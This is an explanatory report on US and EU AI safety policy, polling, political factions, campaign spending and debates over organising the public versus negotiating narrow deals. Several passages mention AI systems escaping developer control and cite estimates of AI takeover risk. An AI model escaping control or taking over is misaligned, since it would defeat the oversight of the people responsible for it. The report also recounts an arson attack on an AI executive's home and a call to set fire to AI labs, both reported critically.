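# Public Opinion on AI Risk and Whether Political Coalitions Can Win Policy Fights over AI

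## The fights over AI policy and who takes part

AI safety measures are rules meant to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as a biological weapon built with its help, a large cyberattack, or a system escaping its developer's control. They range from a duty to publish safety plans to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Polls show wide public worry about AI and wide support for rules on it, but legislatures have been slow to pass binding laws, and most of what they have passed is mild. AI companies, investors, safety researchers, unions, religious conservatives and children's advocates all take part in the dispute, and they do not divide neatly by party. Most of the evidence on elections and campaign money comes from the United States, where states have acted before Congress, which has not yet passed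 a general law on advanced AI.

### The measures in dispute

The proposals can be roughly ordered by how much power they give government over the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day.

Disclosure laws are the least demanding kind of AI regulation. They require a developer to publish, with trade secrets removed, an account of which catastrophic harms its models could contribute to and how it guards against them, and to report serious incidents to the authorities. California adopted the first American law of this kind, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed on 19 December, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Late amendments by New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. Both laws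 apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and only if the developer had revenue of at least $500 million the year before, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so each fine is at most 0.2% of the previous year's revenue for a company above the threshold.

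The next level of regulation requires developers to test their models or meet standards that someone checks. The European Union's AI Act, enacted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and protect them against intrusion. Developers may run the evaluations themselves, according to CSIS. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law to do so. The audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors check whether a company has followed its own safety framework,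 so the company still writes the standard. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar audit rule, but that it was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

Governments' legal power to block an AI model is patchy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, but neither the United States nor the EU has adopted it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment before some services launch to the public, mainly to control what the systems may say. In the United States, a June 2026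 executive order set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to models. CSIS notes that the US government used export controls the same month to bar non-citizens from two models made by the AI company Anthropic. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would create a general blocking power, with appeal to the federal courts, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relays reporting by Reuters. The draft has not become law.

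The top two rungs, a pause and a ban, remain proposals. A pause would halt the training of more powerful models for a set time or until developers met some condition. A ban, such as the one in a bill introduced in Congress in September 2026, would forbid building superintelligence at all. New York has a one-year moratorium on data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, but it restricts only construction, not the training of models. Hochul ordered it in 2026, and Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes it as the first by any state.

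CSIS concludes from its comparison that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes that requirement. Three states have bound some of the richest companies in the world despite strong lobbying, but largely to practices that the leading companies had already adopted. The number of enacted laws is therefore hard to interpret as evidence of the force of public opinion.

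### From the 2023 warnings to the 2026 midterms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported that Elon Musk signed it but the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. Later that year the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That autumn President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit. In 2024 leading companies made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul, the EU enacted its AI Act, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state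 AI laws from a budget bill, and the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that called for removing "onerous regulation". That autumn and winter California and New York enacted their disclosure laws, and campaigners circulated a new statement against superintelligence. In December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Illinois passed its audit law that summer, and the November midterms were the first general-election test of AI campaign money.

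### Super PACs, nonprofits and preemption

Much of that money moves through super PACs, which are United States political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Political nonprofits, known as 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code, often work alongside them. These nonprofits can lobby and advertise, and they can campaign as long as elections are not their main activity. They generally do not have to name their donors. A company can therefore give to a nonprofit, which can fund super PACs or run its own advertisements. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to one such nonprofit, Public First Action, although the law did not require the nonprofit to disclose it. By July, the super PACs affiliated with Public First had spent $16.6 million on congressional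 races, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

Much of the spending concerns preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. Nearly every binding American rule written specifically for frontier AI is a state law, so a federal statute that overrode the states and put little in their place would remove most of those rules. Preemption can also be traded for other provisions. The Senate draft combines federal power to block models with an override of state AI laws, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would limit the override to three years. Whether a president can preempt state laws without Congress is in dispute. Trump's December 2025 order threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.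 The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

### The camps

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), by the executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, Kate Gage, is the fullest recent account of the people shaping American AI politics. It sorts them into six groups by what they believe and who funds them. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* covers much of the same ground with fewer groups and includes more of their history.

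The Tech Right expects abundance from AI. Its members think regulation protects large incumbents and helps China, and they want one light federal law to replace state rules. Their main vehicle is the super PAC Leading the Future. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million. A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, holds about $50 million and discloses no donors, according to an earlier edition of Gage's *The AI Factions*. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* observes that Leading the Future follows the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The faction has allies in the White House but few voters of its own. Leicht's *The Devil You Know* argues that it has offered Trump talent, business ties and intellectual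 cover, whereas the Christian right brings a bloc of votes.

AI Safety is the camp most worried about catastrophe, including human extinction. It wants binding rules on frontier laboratories now, and it wants both parties to take up the issue. Its largest institutional funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has given the field more than $530 million since 2016, by Justen's figures. (Justen works at a journalism centre that Coefficient funds, and discloses this.) The camp's big electoral donor is Anthropic, which had given Public First Action $40 million by November 2026. The camp is badly split over Anthropic. Followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, want frontier development shut down and consider the company hypocritical for joining the race. People nearer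 to Coefficient tend to see it as the cautious developer that can set a standard for the others and warn of danger.

The AI Ethics camp grew out of research in the 2010s on bias in facial recognition and criminal sentencing tools. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, is one of its leading figures. The camp focuses on harms happening now: discrimination, the exploitation of data workers, and more recently copyright and energy use. Many of its members resent the attention that extinction risk gets. Gage finds that the camp has influence but finds no election spending by it.

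The AI Populists are mainly concerned with who controls the technology. They believe most people are open to AI but not to the concentration of wealth and power around it, and they want to make taking AI-industry money a liability for any politician. Their main tactic is slowing data centres, although some of them think this is the wrong fight. Their super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, draws support from AI workers and two educators' unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Gage's earlier edition listed its largest single donor as an OpenAI employee who gave $200,000.

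On the right, MAGA Populists also distrust large technology companies. Their best-known voices are Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley. The faction fears for workers, children, and religious and family life. Its proposals usually include limits on minors' access to chatbots or on data centre construction. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* concedes that the proposals are sometimes vague, especially on jobs. The faction had no super PAC of its own in 2026. Neither did Gage's last group, the Pragmatists, who work on the text of bills and leave campaigns to others.

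According to Gage, AI-focused super PACs on the AI Safety and AI Populist side reported $44.4 million of federal election spending through 6 November 2026, more than the $27.9 million from the Tech Right. Including state races would shift the balance, since Meta's network, the largest at more than $110 million raised, has worked largely in those races. AI companies, their investors and their staff were paying for most of both sides in Gage's earlier edition, which put money from outside the industry at under 2 per cent of the total.

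Some of these differences are hard to see because the camps use the same words. One camp uses "safety" to mean preventing extinction, another to mean preventing discrimination and a third to mean protecting children, while the Tech Right sees it as an excuse for large companies to write rules that shut out small ones. A poll question or bill title that mentions "AI safety" can therefore attract support from people who want quite different laws.

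### Humanist constituencies

Many of the groups that AI safety advocates might recruit fit none of the six factions exactly. This report uses "humanist constituencies" to mean groups of any party that oppose AI or want limits on it in the name of human dignity, work, art, faith, childhood or self-government. The label is for convenience, and not all of these groups use it. They include the actors' and screenwriters' unions, SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild, which are fighting for consent and payment when companies train models on their members' work. They also include child-safety organisations such as Fairplay, rural New York residents who object to data centres, and Humans First, a self-described grassroots conservative organisation chaired by a Tea Party veteran. Some supporters of such causes have backed a common text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

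Most of what these groups ask for is not on the ladder. A copyright payment or an age limit on chatbots does not directly address the risk of a model that could help build a weapon, so an alliance with them rests as much on a bargain as on a shared aim. There are also disagreements within each constituency. Among unions, those in construction want the jobs that data centres bring. Child-safety groups agree that companies should be accountable for harm to children but disagree about age checks. Fairplay supports the checks, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes them as an identity checkpoint on the internet.

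### Where the positions divide

The first disagreement is over whether public support affects policy. Some advocates think a worried majority can force legislators to act once someone organises it. Others think a mildly concerned majority loses to a few companies that care a great deal, and that advocates achieve more by bargaining over details.

People also disagree about whether anything can make rivals restrain themselves. A laboratory or country that slows down alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead. If no law or treaty can prevent that, winning over the public in one country achieves little.

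Advocates also have to choose whom to campaign with and how open to be about their aims. Gage reports that AI Populists regard job loss, deepfakes and surveillance as legitimate concerns in themselves and as "organizing gateways" to larger demands about power and wealth. AI safety advocates who fear extinction could use the same grievances to build support for a pause, but they would then have to decide whether to tell their new allies that this was their goal.

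## The case for a broad public campaign

Some AI safety advocates want to break the deadlock by organising the public. They think AI companies will win any contest decided by money and private access, and that only voters can outweigh them. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most people already want limits on AI.
2. Lawmakers respond to organised constituents.
3. AI safety measures lack political will, not research or draft laws.
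4. People with different worries about AI need the same measures against the same companies.
5. So advocates should organise the public, whatever each person's worry, to demand those measures.

Surveys can test claims about what people want, and the legislative record can test claims about how lawmakers respond and what has held bills up. The premise about shared measures is partly a matter of judgement, since it depends on which harms a person thinks most important. The conclusion also draws on the moral conviction that companies should not impose a risk of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it, and no survey can confirm that conviction.

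### How the argument developed

AI safety began with researchers, executives and a few officials talking mostly in private, partly because they thought publicity might start a race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 essay in favour of going public, concedes that this worry had some merit. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* made the danger famous and also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

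In spring 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause, some advocates began to argue against this caution, saying the field had given up on the public without trying to reach it. In their experience, friends and relatives with no technical background accepted the danger almost at once, while years of debate with AI enthusiasts had changed few minds. This evidence was anecdotal. They also wanted a public campaign because they expected a movement to form with or without them and hoped to have some influence over it.

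Other advocates argued that the feuding AI Safety and AI Ethics camps could campaign together to slow AI down while still disagreeing about the technology. They said the harm comes from the same few companies, which make decisions for everyone with almost no oversight, whether AI is a crude text predictor or close to superintelligence. They cited the campaign against solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, as a precedent. They said a small and poorly funded coalition had held it back for a decade.

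The veto of SB 1047 in 2024 reinforced this mood. Advocates had backed a bill they considered moderate, and frontier companies fought it anyway. Some advocates concluded that moderation had gained them nothing, and that a pause would have to become a serious option before even mild rules could pass. Three states have since passed narrower laws, so the record is now less one-sided.

In June 2025, Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) complained that no movement was holding AI to account. By autumn 2026 there were several attempts to build one. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 22 partner organisations for a walkout on 20 October, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge led by online creators with more than 300 million subscribers,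 calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a membership group called Firebell, whose members would endorse one statement that AI is an emergency and then recruit others. Grace hopes that a single statement will keep the message from drifting. Partner lists and subscriber counts indicate how many people the organisers might reach, but not how many will march or change their vote.

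### Public worry and political will

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) notes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast. But the issue lacks salience, meaning that it matters little to people compared with other issues. Wiblin thinks a good outcome would be much more likely if voters cared more and governments knew it, because politicians dread being blamed for a disaster they were warned about and did nothing to prevent.

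Wiblin also thinks the US government could stop the race if it wanted to. Only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence. They need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. The government could then try to persuade China, bargain with it or threaten it, and sabotage Chinese projects as a last resort. Wiblin thinks all this depends on AI risk becoming the country's first priority, or perhaps its second or third. That would be hard to achieve because AI risk competes with the economy, health care and immigration.

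As modest first steps, Wiblin asks people to tell friends and colleagues about their concerns, post their views online, and write to, call and visit their representatives. Talking to friends and colleagues helps because people judge which views are sensible partly by listening to those they trust. Wiblin reports that automated accounts on X are creating a false impression that most people want to race ahead with AI, and thinks only large numbers of real people can correct it. Wiblin does not know who runs the accounts and is guessing that they sway journalists and officials.

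Alex McCoy, Head of Left Coalition at Humans First, has a simpler reason to organise. McCoy told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that show up will shape the law. If AI safety advocates stay out of politics, the law will reflect other people's concerns.

The claim that political will is the bottleneck rests largely on the fact that governments do not require measures experts already know about. One is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned screening, but it is still not mandatory. AI companies also do not use all known precautions. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry would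 score 59%.

Some researchers have tried to estimate the effect of greater political will on AI risk. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries no harder than it does now, and at about 19% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. Greenblatt's earlier figure for the agreement was about 7%, so the estimates are better treated as one informed person's guess about the direction of the effect. Advocates also point to how the field divides its labour between research and advocacy. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated that American AI governance had the equivalent of about 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates.

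A shortage of political will does not by itself justify a mass campaign. Some people who see this shortage would rather focus on the 100 to 1,000 officials and advisers whose beliefs matter most, many of whom have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. The case for a mass campaign also depends on officials responding to pressure from voters. The claim that political will is the bottleneck also fits some measures better than others. Governments could require outside testing now, but a treaty against superintelligence would need ways to check that other countries were complying, and developing those is partly a research problem.

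### Different worries, the same companies

McCoy describes job losses, surveillance, harm to children and data centres as symptoms of a disease, which is "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" gathering too much power. On this view, people who fear extinction and people who fear for their jobs have the same opponent, and people who fear for their jobs are much easier to find. A San Francisco march against the AI race in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. McCoy expects protests about the symptoms to be the ones that matter.

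John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but wants to "take side roads to get to the destination". He wants advocates to seek out parents anxious about their children and neighbours angry about a data centre. Transformer notes that extinction came last among AI concerns in every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic poll, and suggests that the issue may not get onto the agenda without a coalition. Leicht, by contrast, expects a coalition with so many aims to drop extinction when the bargaining starts.

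The premise that people with different worries need the same measures is most convincing for the boldest demands, which are also the hardest to pass. A pause on more powerful models would help someone who fears extinction, and it would probably also slow the automation of office work and the growth of AI companies' power. A disclosure law would do very little for an illustrator or a nurse, so passing milder laws of this kind would still require a bargain with allies.

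There is also a moral argument for a broad coalition. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for online creators, grew up in India and doubts that a field with so few people from poorer countries can know what would benefit people there. If Singh is right, advocates owe these people a voice even when their priorities make the campaign less effective at preventing extinction. Someone who cares only about reducing that risk will accept allies only if they help reduce it.

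### Moral stigma as the main lever

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, expects less from lawmakers. He thinks the public's main power is moral stigma. If enough people regard building superintelligence as evil and treat its builders accordingly, progress could slow without an election or a treaty.

Miller (2023), in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, first presented this as a forecast. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Miller expected three things to set off a backlash: unemployment among professionals, sexual uses of AI such as deepfake pornography, and violent misuse by terrorists or stalkers. The backlash would then cut off what AI companies need:

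- **Talent.** Researchers would leave the field as friends, relatives and potential partners shunned them. They are used to high status, have little practice at being disliked and could earn good money elsewhere in computing.
- **Money.** Investors would avoid AI companies. The stigma would also spread from an AI unit to its parent company, whose falling share price would push it to sell the unit or close it.
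- **Suppliers.** Chip makers, cloud providers, banks and law firms would refuse the business to protect their own names.
- **Legal freedom.** Legislators would find bans easier to pass, and the public would help to enforce them by reporting offenders.

Miller's precedents are human cloning in the 1990s and chemical weapons, which governments found easier to ban after the public had seen their effects in the First World War. Conversely, American states legalised cannabis as the stigma faded.

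The 2023 essay took no position on whether a backlash would be good. Miller has since advocated one, arguing that regulation and treaties will come too slowly. In Shapira's podcast interview *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, Miller called building AGI "frankly evil" and put the chance of doom at 50%.

Readers of the essay noticed a weakness in the precedents. Few companies stood to make a fortune from mustard gas or cloned people, whereas AI could bring large profits in almost every industry. Miller replied that the great benefits claimed for AGI are speculative, and that a hostile public would stop believing in them. He may be right, but people who already find a product useful will be harder to turn against it. Readers also pointed out that a backlash provoked by deepfakes might be directed only at deepfakes and not at frontier development. Miller is very uncertain whether instincts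 for ostracism can work across billions of people, but he thinks a few million committed and influential people might be enough.

Within the AI safety community, the argument has been about whom to stigmatize. Miller called for stigma against anyone associated with building superintelligence. Critics wanted to limit it to those responsible and spare people who work on self-driving cars or safety, and Miller largely agreed. Even the narrower target would be awkward for a coalition, because it includes Anthropic, the AI Safety camp's largest electoral donor. Ostracism might also have little effect on developers whose friends mostly work in AI. One critic suggested boycotts instead, but Miller doubts that hundreds of millions of people will give up Gmail or Windows.

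Miller rules out violence as wrong for the cause and self-defeating, but others may not. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in the public chat of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organised politics makes such attacks less likely by giving angry people something else to do, and points to the climate movement, which grew for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. That is only one case, and a campaign that calls its opponents evil may have different effects from one about emissions.

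### How Humans in Control plans to organise

Vael Gates founded the grassroots group Humans in Control in January 2026. In August, Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director. The group's charitable arm handles education and training, and its 501(c)(4) arm handles work aimed at candidates. It accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but not from their founders or top executives.

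The group's plan begins with recruiting people through presentations on AI risk, which volunteers give in their own towns. It scheduled a national day of presentations for 14 November 2026. It particularly wants to recruit students, parents and people in rural areas and smaller cities. Paid staff train some recruits as leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. Organisers call this the snowflake model, and it allows a small staff to support many teams as long as the leaders stay. The teams form local and campus chapters, with a focus on states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries. People elsewhere can join a remote programme.

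As the primaries approach, volunteers will go to campaign events and ask candidates of both parties what they would do about AI. The group chose primaries because candidates are still working out their positions and a modest number of volunteers in an early state can get a lot of attention. It wants the next president to take meaningful executive action in early 2029. Its longer-term goal is a verifiable international agreement that no company or country may develop superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that humans can control it.

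Humans in Control presents itself to the public as a movement to protect children, families, communities and future generations. Its ground rules are that AI should help people and not replace them, that companies and governments should be responsible for harm, and that nobody should build AI that humans cannot control. A parent or an office worker could join because of the first two rules without thinking much about the third.

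The group acknowledges this problem and several other ways it could fail. Volunteers may care about present harms and never want to organise around loss of control, or they may campaign for policies that do nothing to reduce that risk. The group relies on training and clear core messages to prevent this, an approach that assumes Leicht is wrong. It may also fail to win trust across party lines. Its leaders report that their message appeals to both sides but admit that the team needs more political diversity, and most of the groups that joined it in the October walkout are progressive. They also say that even a successful grassroots campaign would need diplomats, policy staff and verification experts to produce an agreement.

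Time may be the hardest problem. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, writes that the window for slowing AI is probably short. Grassroots groups are badly short of money, Gates adds, and it would be useful within weeks rather than months. Yet the plan Gates helped design aims at a president who takes office in 2029. Humans in Control responds that it also supports current efforts in Washington, and that trained leaders and local teams can turn to a new target if events move faster. By August 2026 it had started forming teams and giving presentations in several states, but considered it too early to judge whether volunteers would stay and build teams without close help from staff.

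## The case for narrow aims and negotiated deals

Humans in Control worries that its volunteers may drift towards causes that do nothing about loss of control. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks that a mass movement would very likely do the same and that advocates should not build one. Leicht (2025) argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that AI safety has two political assets, authentic public support and credibility among experts, and that a movement would put both at risk. He prefers small single-issue groups and a negotiated deal with the Tech Right in Congress.

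### Why a movement is hard to steer

Leicht begins by arguing that most people who want rules on AI are not thinking about loss of control, so a movement would have to recruit them by appealing to concerns about jobs, the environment or inequality, or to dislike of technology companies. These recruits would rally around a few simple demands and judge their leaders by those demands. If the leaders later changed the demands, many members would feel betrayed, and the movement could split.

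AI safety advocates need to change their demands as the technology changes. Leicht thinks a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a training threshold of 10^25 operations, would already be stuck with an unworkable demand. The EU's AI Act still uses that threshold, though, so he may be overstating how fast such rules become outdated. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Some apparent victories might be harmful, such as companies keeping their strongest models for internal use, where outsiders cannot examine them.

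Leicht's example of a movement that worked is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people with very different grievances behind one demand, but nobody could redirect them to another cause afterwards. In September 2025 he wrote that AI safety had no demand of that size. It now has one in the proposed ban on superintelligence, which is about as simple as leaving the EU, and campaigners have a public statement and a bill in Congress to rally around. But a movement formed to win a ban might be little help to someone negotiating over audits.

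Leicht (2026) also expects lawmakers to choose an easy response to public concern, and sums up the problem in *Seductive Salience* as "AI politics will be about politics, not AI". A legislator who hears that voters want AI regulated can pass a law on chatbots or jobs that does nothing about catastrophe, and get the same credit.

Events in 2026 give this some support. *The year tech started losing* (Weigel 2026) describes a bipartisan backlash against data centres and, on a smaller scale, against AI-powered licence plate cameras. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. *Press Play To Continue* (Leicht 2026) calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". According to a critical reply, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, Leicht thinks the world is in a better position now than it could expect to be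 after a pause, partly because liberal democracies control the supply chain. He also thinks a pause appeals only to the radical wings of the two parties.

The same bill is also evidence against Leicht's view. A comment on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* points out that the bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws protecting workers and the environment and shielding humanity from "existential risks". So populist lawmakers do sometimes address catastrophic risks in their bills. They might not keep such a clause in a final negotiation, though, and Leicht warns that lawmakers can propose bold bills at little political risk when they do not expect them to pass.

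A movement might also fail to mobilise people. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a cross-country study, tested competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less likely to take part in political action. Because the messages were economic, the study does not show how people would respond to a campaign about extinction or children.

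### Manufactured support and narrow groups

Leicht's second worry is that organising the public could discredit support that already exists. He thinks the Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous months building a movement on the populist right, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the angry calls as paid for. Politicians care about 5,000 activists more as a sign of what many other people think than for their own votes, and recruited and placed activists are a poor sign of that.

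But staying out of organising may not protect advocates from this charge. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has already dismissed warnings about AI as "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money", according to Transformer. Politicians can also use polls to check the public mood without relying on activists.

Instead of a movement, Leicht recommends groups that each speak for one constituency on one issue. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse images. Artists could organise over copyright and workers over jobs. A group with one fixed aim is harder to take over, and its mistakes do less damage to everyone else. Leicht also thinks it helps if such groups can't be identified as mainly about AI safety. That advantage would shrink if a journalist found out that AI safety donors were funding them.

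Leicht has a similar concern about radicals. Research on environmental protest suggests that they can help moderates, as long as people can tell the two apart. He doubts people could do so in AI safety, where protest groups and policy organisations may share donors and few outsiders know the field well.

### The risk of violence

If campaigners tell millions of people that a few executives may kill everyone, some listeners may decide that violence is justified. The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home made this concern more urgent.

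Most of what is known about the suspect's motives comes from press reports and police allegations. The attack took place in the early hours of 10 April. Police arrested the suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI. He also posted in PauseAI's public chat, reportedly 34 times over about two years, under a name taken from the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Transformer reports no sign that PauseAI encouraged the attack or knew of it in advance. Within 48 hours police arrested two more people for shooting at the house, who reportedly had no connection to him.

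PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The Center for AI Safety, a cautious organisation, had already acted quickly to distance itself from violent language. Transformer reports that the center parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that people ought to respond to the AI race by going to the companies' laboratories and setting fire to them. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want AI shut down.

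Transformer draws nearly the opposite lesson from the attack and sees organised politics as a safer outlet for anger. It notes that people in AI safety condemned the attack while many social media users outside the field cheered it, so there was plenty of anger that AI safety groups had not organised. The suspect seems to have been worried about extinction, not jobs or data centres. If so, the attack is a reason for anyone describing extinction risk to be careful, including in a book or an expert's open letter, but only a weak reason to avoid a broad coalition. One attack cannot show whether organising makes violence more or less likely.

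### Whether the warnings defeat themselves

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that people who warn of AI catastrophe have sped up the technology they fear, and will do so again if they persuade governments. He thinks the problem began well before anyone tried to build a movement.

Landau-Taylor concludes from the history of the leading AI companies that telling ambitious people a technology is all-powerful makes them want to build it. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. People worried about AI also trained and recruited many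 of the companies' researchers.

Landau-Taylor expects governments to react the same way. The United States has spent a century funding and organising research on every technology it considered important, usually for military purposes. If advocates convince the government that AI will decide humanity's future, it will take over the research, and probably employ the same researchers. Landau-Taylor also argues that delay would not help, because American institutions are getting worse at handling hard problems, and that people who want a good outcome should repair those institutions.

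In Landau-Taylor's account, the people warning of catastrophe have in practice supplied the AI companies with ideas, money and staff. Unions, critics of biased algorithms and people who dislike "AI slop" are separate factions with smaller concerns, and they borrow the scientific authority of those who fear extinction. Opportunists can easily use the people who fear extinction, because they agree on no policy beyond slowing AI down somehow.

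The history is embarrassing for advocates, and the influence of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on OpenAI's founding is consistent with it. The forecast about government has been less accurate so far. In 2026 the United States arranged voluntary early access to new models and restricted foreigners' use of two of them. It was treating AI as a strategic asset but had not moved frontier research into the military.

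The claim that delay is useless is also weak. A reply in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller disasters first. Slower development would give people more time to notice them and fix mistakes. That could help even a declining government, as long as it learns from accidents faster than it decays.

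### Whether the two sides want the same thing

In *Winning the power to lose*, Katja Grace (2025) argues that people who want to speed AI up (accelerationists) and people who want to slow it down are not natural enemies. She writes that "with AI risk, the stakes put most of us on the same side", because everyone gains from a great future and nobody gains from being dead. On this view, the two groups disagree mostly about facts. Accelerationists could win every political fight and still die with everyone else if AI is as dangerous as some people fear.

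Some readers replied that the two sides also have different values. Adam Kaufman pointed out that some people would accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of superintelligence that serves human interests, while others would refuse even a 10% risk of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia. Matthew Barnett, who leans towards acceleration, asked how bad it would be if a delay held back medical advances that could save people's ageing parents and billions of others.

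Logan Riggs roughly quantified this trade-off. About 1% of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI would prevent those deaths, delaying it by a year is worthwhile only if the delay cuts the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point. Michael Dickens objected that this counts only people alive today. Including future generations would justify a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Barnett gives less weight to people who may never exist, and thinks future AIs could matter morally too, so not everything valuable would be lost if AIs replaced humans.

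These comments come from an unusual online community, and Grace claimed only that *most* people are on the same side. But the comments show that better evidence about the danger would not end every dispute over speed. A political deal can work despite such disputes, because each side only has to prefer the deal to what it would otherwise get.

### The bargain with the Tech Right

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht (2025) proposes a trade in which Congress would pass a federal safety law for frontier AI and override some state AI laws in return.

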